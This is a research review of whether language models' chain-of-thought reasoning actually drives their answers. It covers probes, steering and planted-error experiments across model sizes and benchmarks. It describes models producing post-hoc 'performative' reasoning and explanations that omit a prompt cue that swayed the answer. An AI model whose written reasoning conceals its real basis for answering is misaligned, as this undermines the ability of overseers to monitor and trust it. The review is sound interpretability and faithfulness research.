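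The annotators could probably see which answers were correct, and this may have influenced their judgements, as Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge. Their finding is also about removing single steps, so it doesn't transfer directly to the same-answer rate.

To find out whether size matters apart from ease, researchers could compare models on questions matched for direct accuracy. They would ask each model every question directly many times, then select for each model the questions it gets right about half the time. A model's answers with and without reasoning would then no longer agree simply because both are usually correct, and the repeated direct answers would show how often answers change by chance. If ease explains the trend, reasoning should change both models' answers about equally often. If the large model keeps its direct answer more often, something other than ease is making it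 rely less on its reasoning.

The published figures allow a few rough versions of this comparison. On MMLU, the Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters had almost the same accuracy without chain-of-thought, 54% and 55%. Chain-of-thought changed 37% of the smaller model's answers and 43% of the larger one's, so the larger model relied on it slightly more, if anything. The difference shrank to about two points when the options were in different orders. The larger model also answered only 500 questions, compared with 3,520 for the smaller one, and ran in a compressed form.

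The effect of reasoning differs more between Google's Gemma 2 models. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tested the versions with 2 and 9 billion parameters on a logical deduction task. Without reasoning, they scored 62.4% and 65.4%. With reasoning, the smaller model scored 62.2% and the larger one 89.6%. The larger model was plainly using its reasoning, which must have changed at least 24% of its answers. Reasoning may have changed many of the smaller model's answers too, with gains and losses cancelling out.

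A third comparison uses only the questions that a model gets wrong when it answers directly. *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?* (2025) tests a system that lets a model reason only when it seems unsure of its direct answer. Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters answered about 58% of questions correctly without reasoning, and reasoning corrected a wrong answer on another 24.7%. With 32 billion parameters, the figures were about 68% and 18.8%. Reasoning corrected fewer answers in the larger model, as both readings would predict. But if we divide the corrections by the number of wrong direct answers, we get about 59% for both models. Larger size seems to have reduced the number of questions that needed reasoning, without making reasoning less useful on those that still did.

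These comparisons are only suggestive because they match whole tasks or groups of questions. A direct accuracy of 55% could mean that a model gives the correct answer a high probability on about half the questions and a very low one on the rest, or that it gives the correct answer a moderate probability on all of them. Reasoning might affect these two kinds of model very differently, so the matching must be done question by question.

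## Whether the answer is already in the model before it reasons

Comparing a model's answers with and without reasoning gives only indirect evidence of what the model could work out before writing. Researchers can look for the answer more directly in the model's activations, the numbers that its layers produce for each token. If large models rely less on their reasoning because the questions are easy for them, the answer should be detectable before the reasoning starts for easy questions, but only after it starts for hard ones.

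### Probes, forced answers and steering

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from a model's activations. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* uses one of the simplest kinds. The researchers gave each model 500 yes-or-no questions, recorded its activations at the last token before it began to reason, and then let it reason and answer. They subtracted the average activations for the questions it answered "no" from the average for those it answered "yes". Moving activations in the resulting direction makes them more like those that precede a "yes". For a new question, the probe measures how closely the activations line up with this direction.

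The researchers tested the probe on another 500 questions and measured its AUC, which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen "yes" question higher than a randomly chosen "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A probe must be tested on questions it wasn't trained on, because it can memorise the training answers. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained probes of increasing size on activations from before the reasoning in a puzzle task. The largest probe learned 96% of the training answers, but none scored above 20% on new puzzles, where guessing would score about 18%. Activations also encode the question, so another check is to compare the probe with a classifier trained only on the prompt's text. If the two do equally well, the probe may just be picking up clues in the wording.

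To get a forced answer, which the 2023 study called early answering, researchers cut the reasoning short and make the model answer at once. The model still runs all its layers to respond, so it may work out the answer at that moment, just as someone asked for 7 × 8 can reply immediately without having had 56 in mind beforehand. A probe doesn't give the model this extra computation, so it comes closer to showing what was already there.

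But *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) explains that linear probes test whether information is present, not whether the model uses it. To test whether the probe's direction can affect the answer, researchers use steering, which adds that direction, multiplied by some strength, to the activations while the model writes. If this turns "yes" answers into "no" far more often than an equally large push in a random direction does, the probe's direction can influence the answer.

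### Easy and hard questions in two large reasoning models

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion). They used a corrected version of the MMLU exam, whose questions mostly require recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps.

Their probe had to work at any point in a long chain of thought. On MMLU, a linear probe that looked at one token at a time predicted R1's final choice among four options only 32% of the time, averaged over the whole chain. An attention probe, which learns which earlier tokens to draw on, reached 88%. The same kind of probe scored 28% when trained on random labels, but this is a weak check because no probe could learn the real answers that way. More reassuringly, the MMLU probe also predicted 68% of R1's answers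 on GPQA without further training. For GPT-OSS, the figure was 51%.

The researchers compared the probe with forced answers and with a text reader, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Given the reasoning up to a certain point, the reader either named the option the model seemed likely to choose or indicated that this was unclear. On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the start, long before the reader could. On GPQA, their accuracy started much lower, and all three methods improved gradually.

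Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose during the reasoning. A value near 0 means the text reveals the answer about as fast as the probe can read it inside the model. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. The two benchmarks differed less for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227, though its probe also transferred less well to GPQA.

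They call reasoning "performative" if the model keeps writing as if it were still working on a question when its answer is already clear internally. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, even though the probe had assigned over 90% probability to its eventual answer from the beginning.

Part of the early gap comes from how the comparison is set up. At the start, the reader has no text to read and is instructed to be cautious rather than guess, while a forced answer at the same point is the model's direct answer. The large gap on MMLU therefore partly reflects R1's ability to answer most of these questions directly, and the objection about accuracy applies here too. A model that has a likely answer and checks the alternatives before stating it would also show a gap.

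The researchers' test of early stopping is less open to this problem. They ended the reasoning once the probe was confident enough and used the probe's prediction as the answer. In their abstract, they report saving up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA with similar accuracy, but the savings depend on the confidence required. Stopping early saved 68% of R1's tokens on MMLU with a 95% threshold and 50% on GPQA with an 80% threshold, keeping 97% of its accuracy in both cases. Most of the text on MMLU therefore added little to accuracy, as the hypothesis predicts. But hard questions also had a long stretch of unnecessary post-hoc text after the answer had emerged.

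On school maths problems, the answer can emerge late in a model's reasoning. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), researchers stopped two small Qwen models after each step of their reasoning and asked for the answer. Fewer than 4% of the correct answers were available after the first step.

Some of the text on MMLU did reflect real reasoning. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark turning points, where R1 corrected itself, had a new insight or reconsidered. In 215 of 522 responses, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that. These responses contained 2.0 turning points per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the rest. GPT-OSS showed a similar difference, with 5.3 in the confident responses and 9.6 in the rest. Turning points therefore go with real uncertainty, but these figures don't support the abstract's stronger claim that they occur "almost exclusively" alongside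 large shifts in belief.

Their timing is also less consistent. On MMLU, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's confidence as at other times, but not on GPQA. The results also changed substantially with the window length and the threshold for a large shift. Backtracking is a reasonable sign that a response involved some uncertainty, but it doesn't reliably show when the model's internal answer changed.

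### Changing the answer from inside

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* tested five smaller instruction-tuned models that were not trained to reason at length. The models judged whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from facts about an ordering, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sport was plausible. The table gives the AUC, for each model and task, of the best probe that used activations from before any reasoning.

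| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Social judgement | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Sports | 0.924 | 0.956 | 0.808 | 0.903 | 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 | 0.878 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.778 |

As the hypothesis predicts, reasoning improved accuracy most on logical deduction, where the probes were worst at reading the answer in advance. Reasoning raised the largest Qwen model's accuracy on that task from 78.4% to 88.6%, but left its score on social judgement about the same.

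The researchers also steered the models. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and pushed its activations towards the opposite answer at every token it wrote. This was more effective at changing answers than a random push of the same size for every model and task, and the difference was clearest in the two largest models. Strong random pushes also changed up to about half of the answers, as we would expect if they reduced the model to guessing between two options.

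The text often changed along with the answer. In one example, the model first said correctly that Lionel Messi could not plausibly have shot a free throw. After steering, it wrote that he was a basketball player and gave the opposite answer. The researchers call this confabulation, meaning false premises that support the new answer. In other cases, which they call non-entailment, the premises stayed correct but the conclusion didn't follow. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that they were.

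They argue from these cases that the direction encodes the answer itself. A confabulated argument takes some reasoning ability, so steering had not simply broken the model, and in non-entailment the answer changed without support from the text. However, a language model judge classified many of the steered responses, and in a random sample of 200 it labeled 108 as having both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow, compared with only 47 as confabulation and 40 as non-entailment. Incoherent responses became more common as the steering got stronger, so some of the answers may well have changed because steering damaged the model.

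A more specific problem is that the researchers kept steering while the model wrote its final answer. This may have pushed its last word towards "yes" or "no", which would also explain non-entailment. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer begins.

The results were much weaker for the one reasoning model they tested, GPT-OSS with 20 billion parameters. The probe's AUC passed 0.9 only for anachronisms, and even on that task, steering changed barely more answers than a random push did. The researchers suspect that reasoning models settle their answers mostly during the chain of thought. They also acknowledge that their steering method may be too weak for such models.

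Other reasoning models have responded to steering, though on a different kind of choice. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model would call a software tool or reply without one. For two models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, a linear probe predicted the choice before the first reasoning token with an AUC above 0.9. The strongest steering reversed the choice in 11% to 79% of cases, depending on the model, the test set and whether it pushed toward or away from a tool call. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

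In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool was for setting the volume. The model normally declined, but when steered, it argued for setting the volume to 100 and then did so.

Esakkiraja and colleagues left the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model out of their steering experiments because it sends each token through only some parts of the network, which requires a different steering technique. The weak steering result in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* may therefore be partly due to the method. That wouldn't explain why the model's answers were also harder to read on three of the four tasks. Tool decisions may be easier to predict, since the prompt lists the tools and on one of the two test sets the list can be empty.

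Some decisions about how to act form late in the reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) examines a model that can act or abstain. Three-quarters of the way through the model's reasoning, a probe predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.64 to 0.68, only slightly better than the 0.631 of a classifier that used only the text. At the end of the reasoning, the probe's AUC was 0.976.

### How confidence moves during the reasoning

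Training also affects when an answer settles. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of model: instruction-tuned models, reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, and distilled models, which learn to reason by imitating the output of a stronger reasoning model. The questions covered common sense, law school admission tests and graduate-level science. After each step of reasoning, the researchers made the model answer and recorded the probability it gave to the option it eventually chose.

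On average, distilled models ended with a different answer from their initial one in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for instruction-tuned models and 24% for reasoning models. Instruction-tuned models' confidence mostly stayed flat, except on hard questions such as those in GPQA. Distilled models' confidence rose, often sharply at the last step. Of the two reasoning models, Qwen3-32B's confidence mostly stayed flat outside GPQA, while QwQ-32B's changed more even when its answer stayed the same.

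The effect of reasoning varied widely between the tasks in these averages. On common-sense questions, Qwen3-32B scored 85% without reasoning and 84% with it. On the analytical reasoning part of the law test, it scored 32% without reasoning and 89% with it, so reasoning must have changed at least 57% of its answers. The model depended on reasoning much more for the law test than for the common-sense questions, roughly as the ease hypothesis predicts.

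The distilled models fit less well. On the common-sense questions, which had five options, the 32-billion distilled Qwen model scored 19% without reasoning and 86% with it. An instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 model of the same size scored 87% without reasoning. The distilled model probably still had this knowledge but was bad at answering when it had to skip the reasoning it had learned to write, although it scored 86% on reading comprehension either way. Accuracy without reasoning can therefore understate the information a model has, and the 65% figure probably overstates how often distilled models had to work out something new.

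Lewis-Lim and colleagues also added cues to the prompts, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, and examined cases where the model switched to that option. In some distilled models, confidence in the suggested answer rose during the reasoning rather than starting high, yet the reasoning never acknowledged the cue. The reasoning had helped lead the model to the answer but left out an important reason for it. In the reasoning models, confidence in the suggested answer was often high from the start and stayed there, even when the text acknowledged the cue. A flat confidence curve is therefore evidence that a model relied little on its reasoning, but not that its explanation was inaccurate.

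### A leaning or a decision

Even when a probe can confidently read an answer from a model's activations, the model may still change it. Boppana and colleagues describe an MMLU response in which R1 had to say what a line of Python code would print. The probe predicted the answer that was correct for Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as R1 went through the options. At step 38, R1 considered the difference between Python 2 and Python 3, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer.

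The probe may also detect something that only tends to accompany the answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* checked which words its probe directions made more likely, and for anachronisms these included "impossible". The paper doubts that a model has a separate internal feature for "my answer is A". It argues that the probes find general concepts such as plausibility, and that such a concept can reasonably be called the answer when its presence is enough to determine what the model will say. But a sentence about someone using an iPhone at Iwo Jima could evoke impossibility before the model has decided anything. The probe would then be detecting evidence for an answer, which on an easy question predicts the answer almost perfectly.

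The researchers' tests on the written reasoning suggest that many of these answers were not fixed. When they replaced the reasoning behind correct answers with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 model-task pairs. One exception was the larger Gemma model on sports, where 52% changed even though the probe's AUC was 0.956. The unfamiliar format may be partly responsible, because this model scored 77.8% on sports when asked for direct answers in the ordinary way. Even so, being able to predict an answer in advance did not guarantee that the model could give it without reasoning.

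The researchers also had GPT-5 alter the models' reasoning to imply the opposite answer. On the anachronisms task, this changed between 52% and 78% of answers, while deleting the reasoning had changed only 2% to 14%. The models did not need their reasoning on this task, but they followed misleading reasoning. So e, the chance in the earlier formula that written reasoning changes an answer the model could give directly, was apparently small for the models' own reasoning and large for misleading reasoning.

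Han and colleagues suggest that a probe may also be detecting the option the model is about to mention. Using puzzles with several candidate answers, they read the activations just before a model named a wrong candidate for the first time. In a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, one probe predicted that candidate 97% of the time. Another probe, trained to predict the final answer from the same activations, was right 22% of the time, against 19% for guessing. In an exploratory experiment, they swapped in activations from before the model named a different candidate. This changed which candidate the model named next in 70% of cases, but changed the final answer in only 0.5%.

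This problem does not seem to account for early answers on MMLU. Han and colleagues repeated the comparison on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from the Qwen3 family, using the kind of attention probe from *Reasoning Theater*. At points where the model was about to mention an option other than its final answer, a probe for the final answer beat always guessing the most common letter by 63 percentage points, while a probe for the option about to be mentioned beat it by 23. The final answer was readable before the model had referred to any option. On questions the model got wrong, the final-answer probe predicted the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12%, so it was not just working out the correct answers.

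The contrast fits the ease hypothesis, since the puzzles required reasoning, while many MMLU questions require only recall. But Han and colleagues changed the model, the task and the probe together, and an attempt to separate these factors failed because some probes did not train properly. They also stress that even a strong final-answer signal doesn't show when a model settles on its answer.

### Differences between model sizes

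Boppana and colleagues compared R1 with four distilled models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On MMLU, probes could generally read the final answer more easily at the start of the reasoning in larger models. Averaged over the whole reasoning, the best probe was right 55% of the time for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 73% for the 32-billion-parameter model and 88% for R1. In the smallest model, the probe began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half. The gap between the probe and the text reader was also narrower in smaller models, at least early on. The researchers conclude that these models had more need to reason about the same questions.

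This supports the first step of the hypothesis, that larger models have more answers available before they write. It is weaker evidence about size itself, because R1 also differs from the other models in training. The distilled models in the study by Lewis-Lim and colleagues often did badly without reasoning, even at 32 billion parameters, so some of the jump between 32 and 671 billion parameters may come from distillation. Among the distilled models, probe results were largely similar at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and many probes for the 14-billion model failed, possibly because the training of the probes was unstable.

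The models in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* allow a cleaner comparison, since those in each family share a general design and training. On logical deduction, the AUC was 0.688 for the smaller Gemma model and 0.878 for the larger one, so the larger model's answer was more readable before it reasoned. Yet the larger model also depended more on its reasoning. Deleting the reasoning changed 20% of its correct answers, against 2% for the smaller model, which gained nothing from reasoning on this task. The larger model also followed misleading reasoning about anachronisms more often, in 70% of cases against 52%. Each percentage comes from only 50 responses.

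Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested some models in both 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions but did not analyse the effect of size. No study here compares models of different sizes on questions that are equally hard for them. Larger models seem able to answer more questions before they write any reasoning, but these experiments can't show whether these models would also rely less on their reasoning for questions they can't answer without it.

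## Whether reliance rises as questions get harder

If low reliance comes from easy questions, a model should depend more on its written steps as questions get harder for it. Results from the 2023 addition tasks fit this prediction, but those experiments only compared answers with and without reasoning. Jia and Mu planted errors in reasoning that had led to correct answers, and found that models followed the errors much more often on harder tasks. However, they measured difficulty by a model's accuracy with reasoning. When difficulty is measured by accuracy without reasoning, one of their three benchmarks contradicts the pattern.

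### One wrong step

Jia and Mu worked mainly with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, which answered questions from GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). BBH is mostly logic, arithmetic and algorithmic puzzles. They kept the 7,691 questions that the model answered correctly in at least three written steps. They then changed one step and made the model continue from there, as in the added-mistakes test of 2023, but they also classified what it did next.

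In their example, a woman has 5 apples and buys 3 more, and the model writes that 5 + 3 = 8. The researchers change this step so that she buys 7 more and has 12. The model can now do one of three things:

- It ignores the error and writes that she has 8 apples.
- It corrects the error openly, pointing out that the problem says 3 and not 7, and gets 8.
- It follows the error and answers 12.

On GSM8K, the errors were changed numbers or operators. On MMLU and BBH, they were false statements, such as a confident claim that a wrong option is correct or a reason to rule out the right one. Gemma followed the error in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BBH. Its accuracy was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9% respectively, so it followed errors more often on benchmarks where it was less accurate.

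It is hard to tell whether a model ignored an error or corrected it. Jia and Mu used a language model for much of the sorting. When they had it re-sort the cases in which Gemma had not followed the error, using four differently worded instructions, the share it classed as ignoring ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) describes a similarly ambiguous case, in which a model changed its approach after an arithmetic error, as if it had noticed something wrong, but never mentioned the error. It is much easier to tell whether a model followed an error, and two human annotators agreed on this in all 500 cases they checked.

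### Harder tasks or different errors

GSM8K differed from the other benchmarks in both difficulty and the type of error inserted into the reasoning. To separate the two effects, Jia and Mu also inserted false statements into GSM8K reasoning and changed numbers in the reasoning for harder tasks, including BBH's multistep arithmetic. The table shows how often Gemma followed each type of error.

| Type of error | GSM8K | BBH multistep arithmetic |
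|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operator | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement in words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Gemma followed both types of error more often on the harder task. The size of a numerical error hardly mattered, since adding 1 to a number had about the same effect as doubling it. But the type of error made a difference of 46 percentage points on multistep arithmetic, compared with the 12 points that difficulty added for false statements. Jia and Mu explain that in arithmetic tasks, a changed number damages the calculation itself.

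They also fitted a logistic regression to 28,584 continuations, using the type of error, the difficulty of the task and the interaction between them to predict whether the model would follow the error. They ranked the tasks from easiest to hardest as GSM8K, MMLU, most of BBH and multistep arithmetic. Difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the reduction in deviance (a measure of how badly the regression fits the data), type of error for 0.8% and the interaction for 0.4%.

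The 98.8% is difficulty's share of what the three factors explain together, and a rough calculation from the published rates suggests that they explain only about 11% of the total deviance. The hardest level in the regression contained only numerical errors, so the regression could not separate difficulty from type there. When the researchers treated all of BBH as one level, difficulty's share was still 97.1%. Difficulty as they ranked it is therefore the stronger predictor across the whole dataset, although type matters a great deal on some tasks.

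Comparisons within MMLU avoid most of these problems, because every subject uses the same format and the same kinds of error. Gemma followed 7.5% of errors in high-school psychology, where its accuracy was 93%, and 52.2% in college mathematics, where its accuracy was 36%. The highest rate was 53.7%, in global facts. The pattern has exceptions, such as high-school physics, where Gemma was more accurate than in electrical engineering (67% and 60%) but followed errors more often (35.2% and 25.8%). Jia and Mu consider the differences between MMLU subjects their cleanest evidence.

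### Accuracy with reasoning and without it

The ease hypothesis concerns questions that a model can answer directly, but Jia and Mu measured difficulty by "base accuracy", which their counts show they obtained with reasoning. On GSM8K, for instance, Gemma answered 760 of 879 questions correctly with at least three written steps, which equals the 86.5% base accuracy they report. The figures for MMLU and BBH match in the same way.

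We take direct accuracy from *To CoT or not to CoT?*, in which Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested 14 models on 20 datasets with and without reasoning. The models included Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the second model in Jia and Mu's study. The table shows these two models' direct accuracy beside Jia and Mu's results. The two studies used different prompts and may have used different questions, so small differences mean little.

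| Model | Benchmark | Base accuracy (%) | Direct accuracy (%) | Errors followed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | GSM8K | 86.5 | 24.9 | 3.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | MMLU | 74.8 | 71.4 | 22.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | BBH | 57.9 | 50.8 | 40.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 55.3 | 18.5 | 12.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 40.8 | 67.5 | 62.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BBH | 40.1 | 45.6 | 65.5 |

Both models have by far their lowest direct accuracy on GSM8K, and they also follow errors least often there. If models followed errors mainly on questions they couldn't answer directly, GSM8K should have had the highest rate.

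The difference is too large for prompts to explain. At most about 29% of the GSM8K questions tested were ones Gemma could answer directly (24.9 ÷ 86.5), even if every question it can answer directly was among those it answered correctly with reasoning. So at least 71% were questions it could not answer directly. If it had followed errors only on those, the rate for them would still be only 5.5% (3.9 ÷ 0.71). This estimate is rough because the number of planted errors varied by question.

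Jia and Mu attribute the GSM8K result to "arithmetic shortcuts" that let the model reach the answer without using the altered reasoning, and they describe reasoning on easy tasks as decorative. But Sprague and colleagues found that reasoning raised Gemma's accuracy on GSM8K from 24.9% to 89.2%, so it must have changed at least 64% of the answers. Gemma depends on its written reasoning on this benchmark, even though a single wrong step rarely changes its answer.

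Base accuracy doesn't explain all the results either. Llama on GSM8K and Gemma on BBH had similar base accuracy (55.3% and 57.9%), but Llama followed 12.4% of errors and Gemma 40.9%. Llama's base accuracy is also suspiciously low. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* reports that the same model scored 73.6% on GSM8K and 71.3% on MMLU with reasoning. If Jia and Mu's figure counts only correct answers with enough written steps, as it does for Gemma, it may partly measure how often Llama writes in the required format. That weakens their suggestion that Llama followed more errors than Gemma because the same tasks were harder for Llama.

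### Recovering without knowing the answer

A model that ignores a planted error may not have known the answer beforehand. It can still read the question, and it can write any amount of text after the error. In the apples example, it can look back at the question, see that the woman bought 3 apples, and redo the sum. The model may be less likely to do this when it has to continue from the error than when it is asked for the answer in a separate turn, but it still can, contrary to Jia and Mu's argument that continuing prevents it.

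*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) proposes how a model could recover from errors in its chain of thought. If an error changes a number that appeared earlier, the model can detect the mismatch and copy the original number. If the error is in a newly calculated result, the model has less information for correcting it. If later steps then repeat the wrong result, the repetition can make it look correct. The paper therefore predicts that models will recover most often from copying errors and least often from errors already repeated in later steps.

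This may help explain the difference between GSM8K and multistep arithmetic. According to *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B fails at multistep arithmetic when prompted for a direct answer, and it answers fewer than a fifth of GSM8K questions directly. Yet Jia and Mu found that the model followed about 78% of numerical errors on multistep arithmetic and about 12% on GSM8K. Its ability to answer directly can hardly explain such a large difference, because it mostly couldn't do so on either task.

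A possible reason is that errors in GSM8K are easier to repair. Word problems state most of their numbers in plain sentences, and each step is usually a simple calculation. Suppose a model has to calculate (4 × 7 − 9) × (3 + 5 × 2). It writes 19 for the first bracket, and an experimenter changes this to 29. The question doesn't contain the number 19, so the model can find the error only by recalculating the bracket. Otherwise, it multiplies 29 by 13.

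The position of an error also affects how often the model follows it. Jia and Mu found that Gemma followed 33.5% of errors a quarter of the way through the reasoning, compared with 22.5% three-quarters of the way through. By the later point, the model has most of the correct reasoning in its context, possibly including the result it needs, so its recovery is only weak evidence that it could have answered correctly before it began to write.

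Other experiments don't show reliance simply rising with difficulty. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted errors in the reasoning of models with 7 to 671 billion parameters. Relative to their normal performance, the models recovered more often on MATH, a set of competition problems, than on the easier GSM8K. MATH is also harder to answer directly. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Llama 3.1 8B scored 4.7% on MATH and 13.8% on GSM8K without reasoning.

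Models may also treat planted errors differently from their own mistakes. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* looked for cases where a model made a mistake and silently fixed it in a later step. It found none except where the model had probably seen the problem in training, which supports nostalgebraist's worry about planted text.

### Guessing and deference

MMLU is the fairest of the three benchmarks for testing the ease hypothesis, because accuracy on it is almost the same with and without reasoning. Sprague and colleagues found that Gemma scored 73.8% with reasoning and 71.4% without. Gemma therefore probably does badly without reasoning in the same subjects where it does badly with it. Error-following increases from easy to hard subjects, as the hypothesis predicts.

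However, Jia and Mu tested only questions that Gemma had answered correctly, and in hard subjects many of those answers may have been lucky guesses. Suppose, crudely, that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among four options. To score 36% in college mathematics, it would have to know about 15% of the answers and guess another 21% correctly, so lucky guesses would make up about 59% of its correct answers. If any disturbance made it guess again, three-quarters of the lucky guesses would become wrong, and 44% of the tested answers would change even if the model never followed an error. The same calculation gives 2% for high-school psychology. The observed rates were 52.2% for college mathematics and 7.5% for high-school psychology.

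Real models don't guess this evenly, and there is some evidence that they use the planted errors. When Gemma ended with a wrong answer on MMLU, its continuation repeated 3.8% of the words that were new in the altered step, compared with 1.9% when it ignored the error. The difference is small, but it is in the direction we would expect if Gemma used the errors. Jia and Mu don't report a better control, such as rewording a step without changing its meaning and counting how many answers changed.

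An unsure model may also defer to a confident claim. Gemma followed errors that asserted a wrong answer 31.0% of the time on MMLU, but errors that only contradicted a factual premise 8.5% of the time. When the researchers planted claims about the final answer in Llama's GSM8K reasoning, it wrote nothing more in 97.7% of cases, apparently because it took the claim as the end of its response. The researchers call this deference and leave the result out of their main comparison. A model that stops there has accepted someone else's answer instead of building on its own steps.

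In hard subjects, models therefore follow errors more often both because they depend on the written text and because they are uncertain about the answer. This objection applies less to multistep arithmetic, since a model is very unlikely to guess the right whole number.

### Uncertain labels on BIG-Bench Hard

The BBH figure of 40.9% is probably too high. Jia and Mu had the two annotators check 35 BBH continuations that a simple rule had marked as wrong, and 14 of them had reached the correct answer. The scoring program had misread answers given as words or option letters, often by treating a stray letter "A" as the answer.

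In a small random sample, the annotators found that Gemma followed the error in 6 of 25 cases on BBH, 4 of 27 on MMLU and none of 8 on GSM8K. The original labels gave 11 of 25 for BBH. The order of the benchmarks is unchanged, but the difference between 24% on BBH and 15% on MMLU could easily be chance in samples this small. Multistep arithmetic has whole-number answers, which the program compared as numbers, so this fault should not affect the 64.5% result, but the annotators did not check any of those cases.

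### A reasoning model breaks the order

The third model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model distilled from R1. It followed 5.1% of errors on GSM8K, 2.7% on MMLU and 16.8% on BBH. Its base accuracy was 38.5%, 52.4% and 20.2% respectively, lower than Gemma's on every benchmark. It followed far fewer errors than Gemma on all but GSM8K.

Jia and Mu suggest that reinforcement learning gave the model a habit of checking its work. The model is distilled, so it would have picked up this habit from R1. They also warn that the benchmarks are not fully comparable for this model. They kept only responses with at least four steps after the thinking section, which may have changed the mix of MMLU questions. GSM8K accuracy was far below the roughly 85% in public results, which they attribute to always choosing the most likely next token.

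The position of the errors suggests a simpler explanation. The model thinks at length before writing a numbered solution, and the researchers altered only the solution. If the thinking stayed in its context, as it normally would, the model could copy the right figure or even the final answer from there. Its answer would still depend on written reasoning, but on a part the researchers left intact. They could test this by planting the error in the thinking instead.

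Other studies disagree about whether reasoning training makes models better at recovering from errors. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, R1 was the only model whose performance did not drop meaningfully after a planted error. But two non-reasoning models with 70 and 72 billion parameters recovered about as well on MATH as QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by reinforcement learning on competition problems. After training on clean problems alone, the model solved 19% of problems that began with flawed reasoning, worse than before training. When the training included flawed reasoning, it solved 24%. Recovery therefore depends partly on what a model was trained on, not only on how hard the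 question is.

### Separating the explanations

Jia and Mu tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. They lacked the computing power to run the full test on models of 70 billion or more, so their results concern question difficulty within small models and can't show whether reliance falls with size. The models also come from different developers, so differences between them could have many causes besides ability.

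A stronger experiment would have the model answer each question directly several times, to sort the questions by whether it can answer them without chain-of-thought. It would then plant an error in the model's reasoning and compare two conditions, one where the model must answer immediately and one where it can keep writing. If the model recovered in both conditions on questions it could answer directly, it probably didn't need the altered step. If it recovered only when it could keep writing, the recovery would depend on the text written after the error. The second result seems more likely on GSM8K, where Gemma rarely follows an error but usually can't answer directly.

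## How much models can do without writing anything down

If "easy" means that a model can answer directly, the ease hypothesis depends on how much a model can work out without written steps, and on how fast that amount grows. Recent models can manage a few steps that each depend on the last, or maths that would take a person two or three minutes. This limit isn't fixed, because some models do noticeably better when the prompt contains extra text, even just a row of dots.

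### Why the number of layers sets a limit

Five coloured cups stand in a row, and each instruction in a list swaps the cups in two positions. The red cup starts in position 1, and the instructions are to swap 1 and 3, then 3 and 4, then 4 and 2. The red cup moves to 3, then 4, then 2. Working out what the second swap does to it requires knowing the result of the first.

A transformer could take a shortcut by working out what each neighbouring pair of swaps does to the whole row, all at the same time, then combining the pairs into fours and the fours into eights. Eight swaps would take three rounds and 1,000 would take ten. But longer lists eventually need more rounds, while the number of layers stays the same. If the model writes down the arrangement after every swap, it only has to do one swap at a time.

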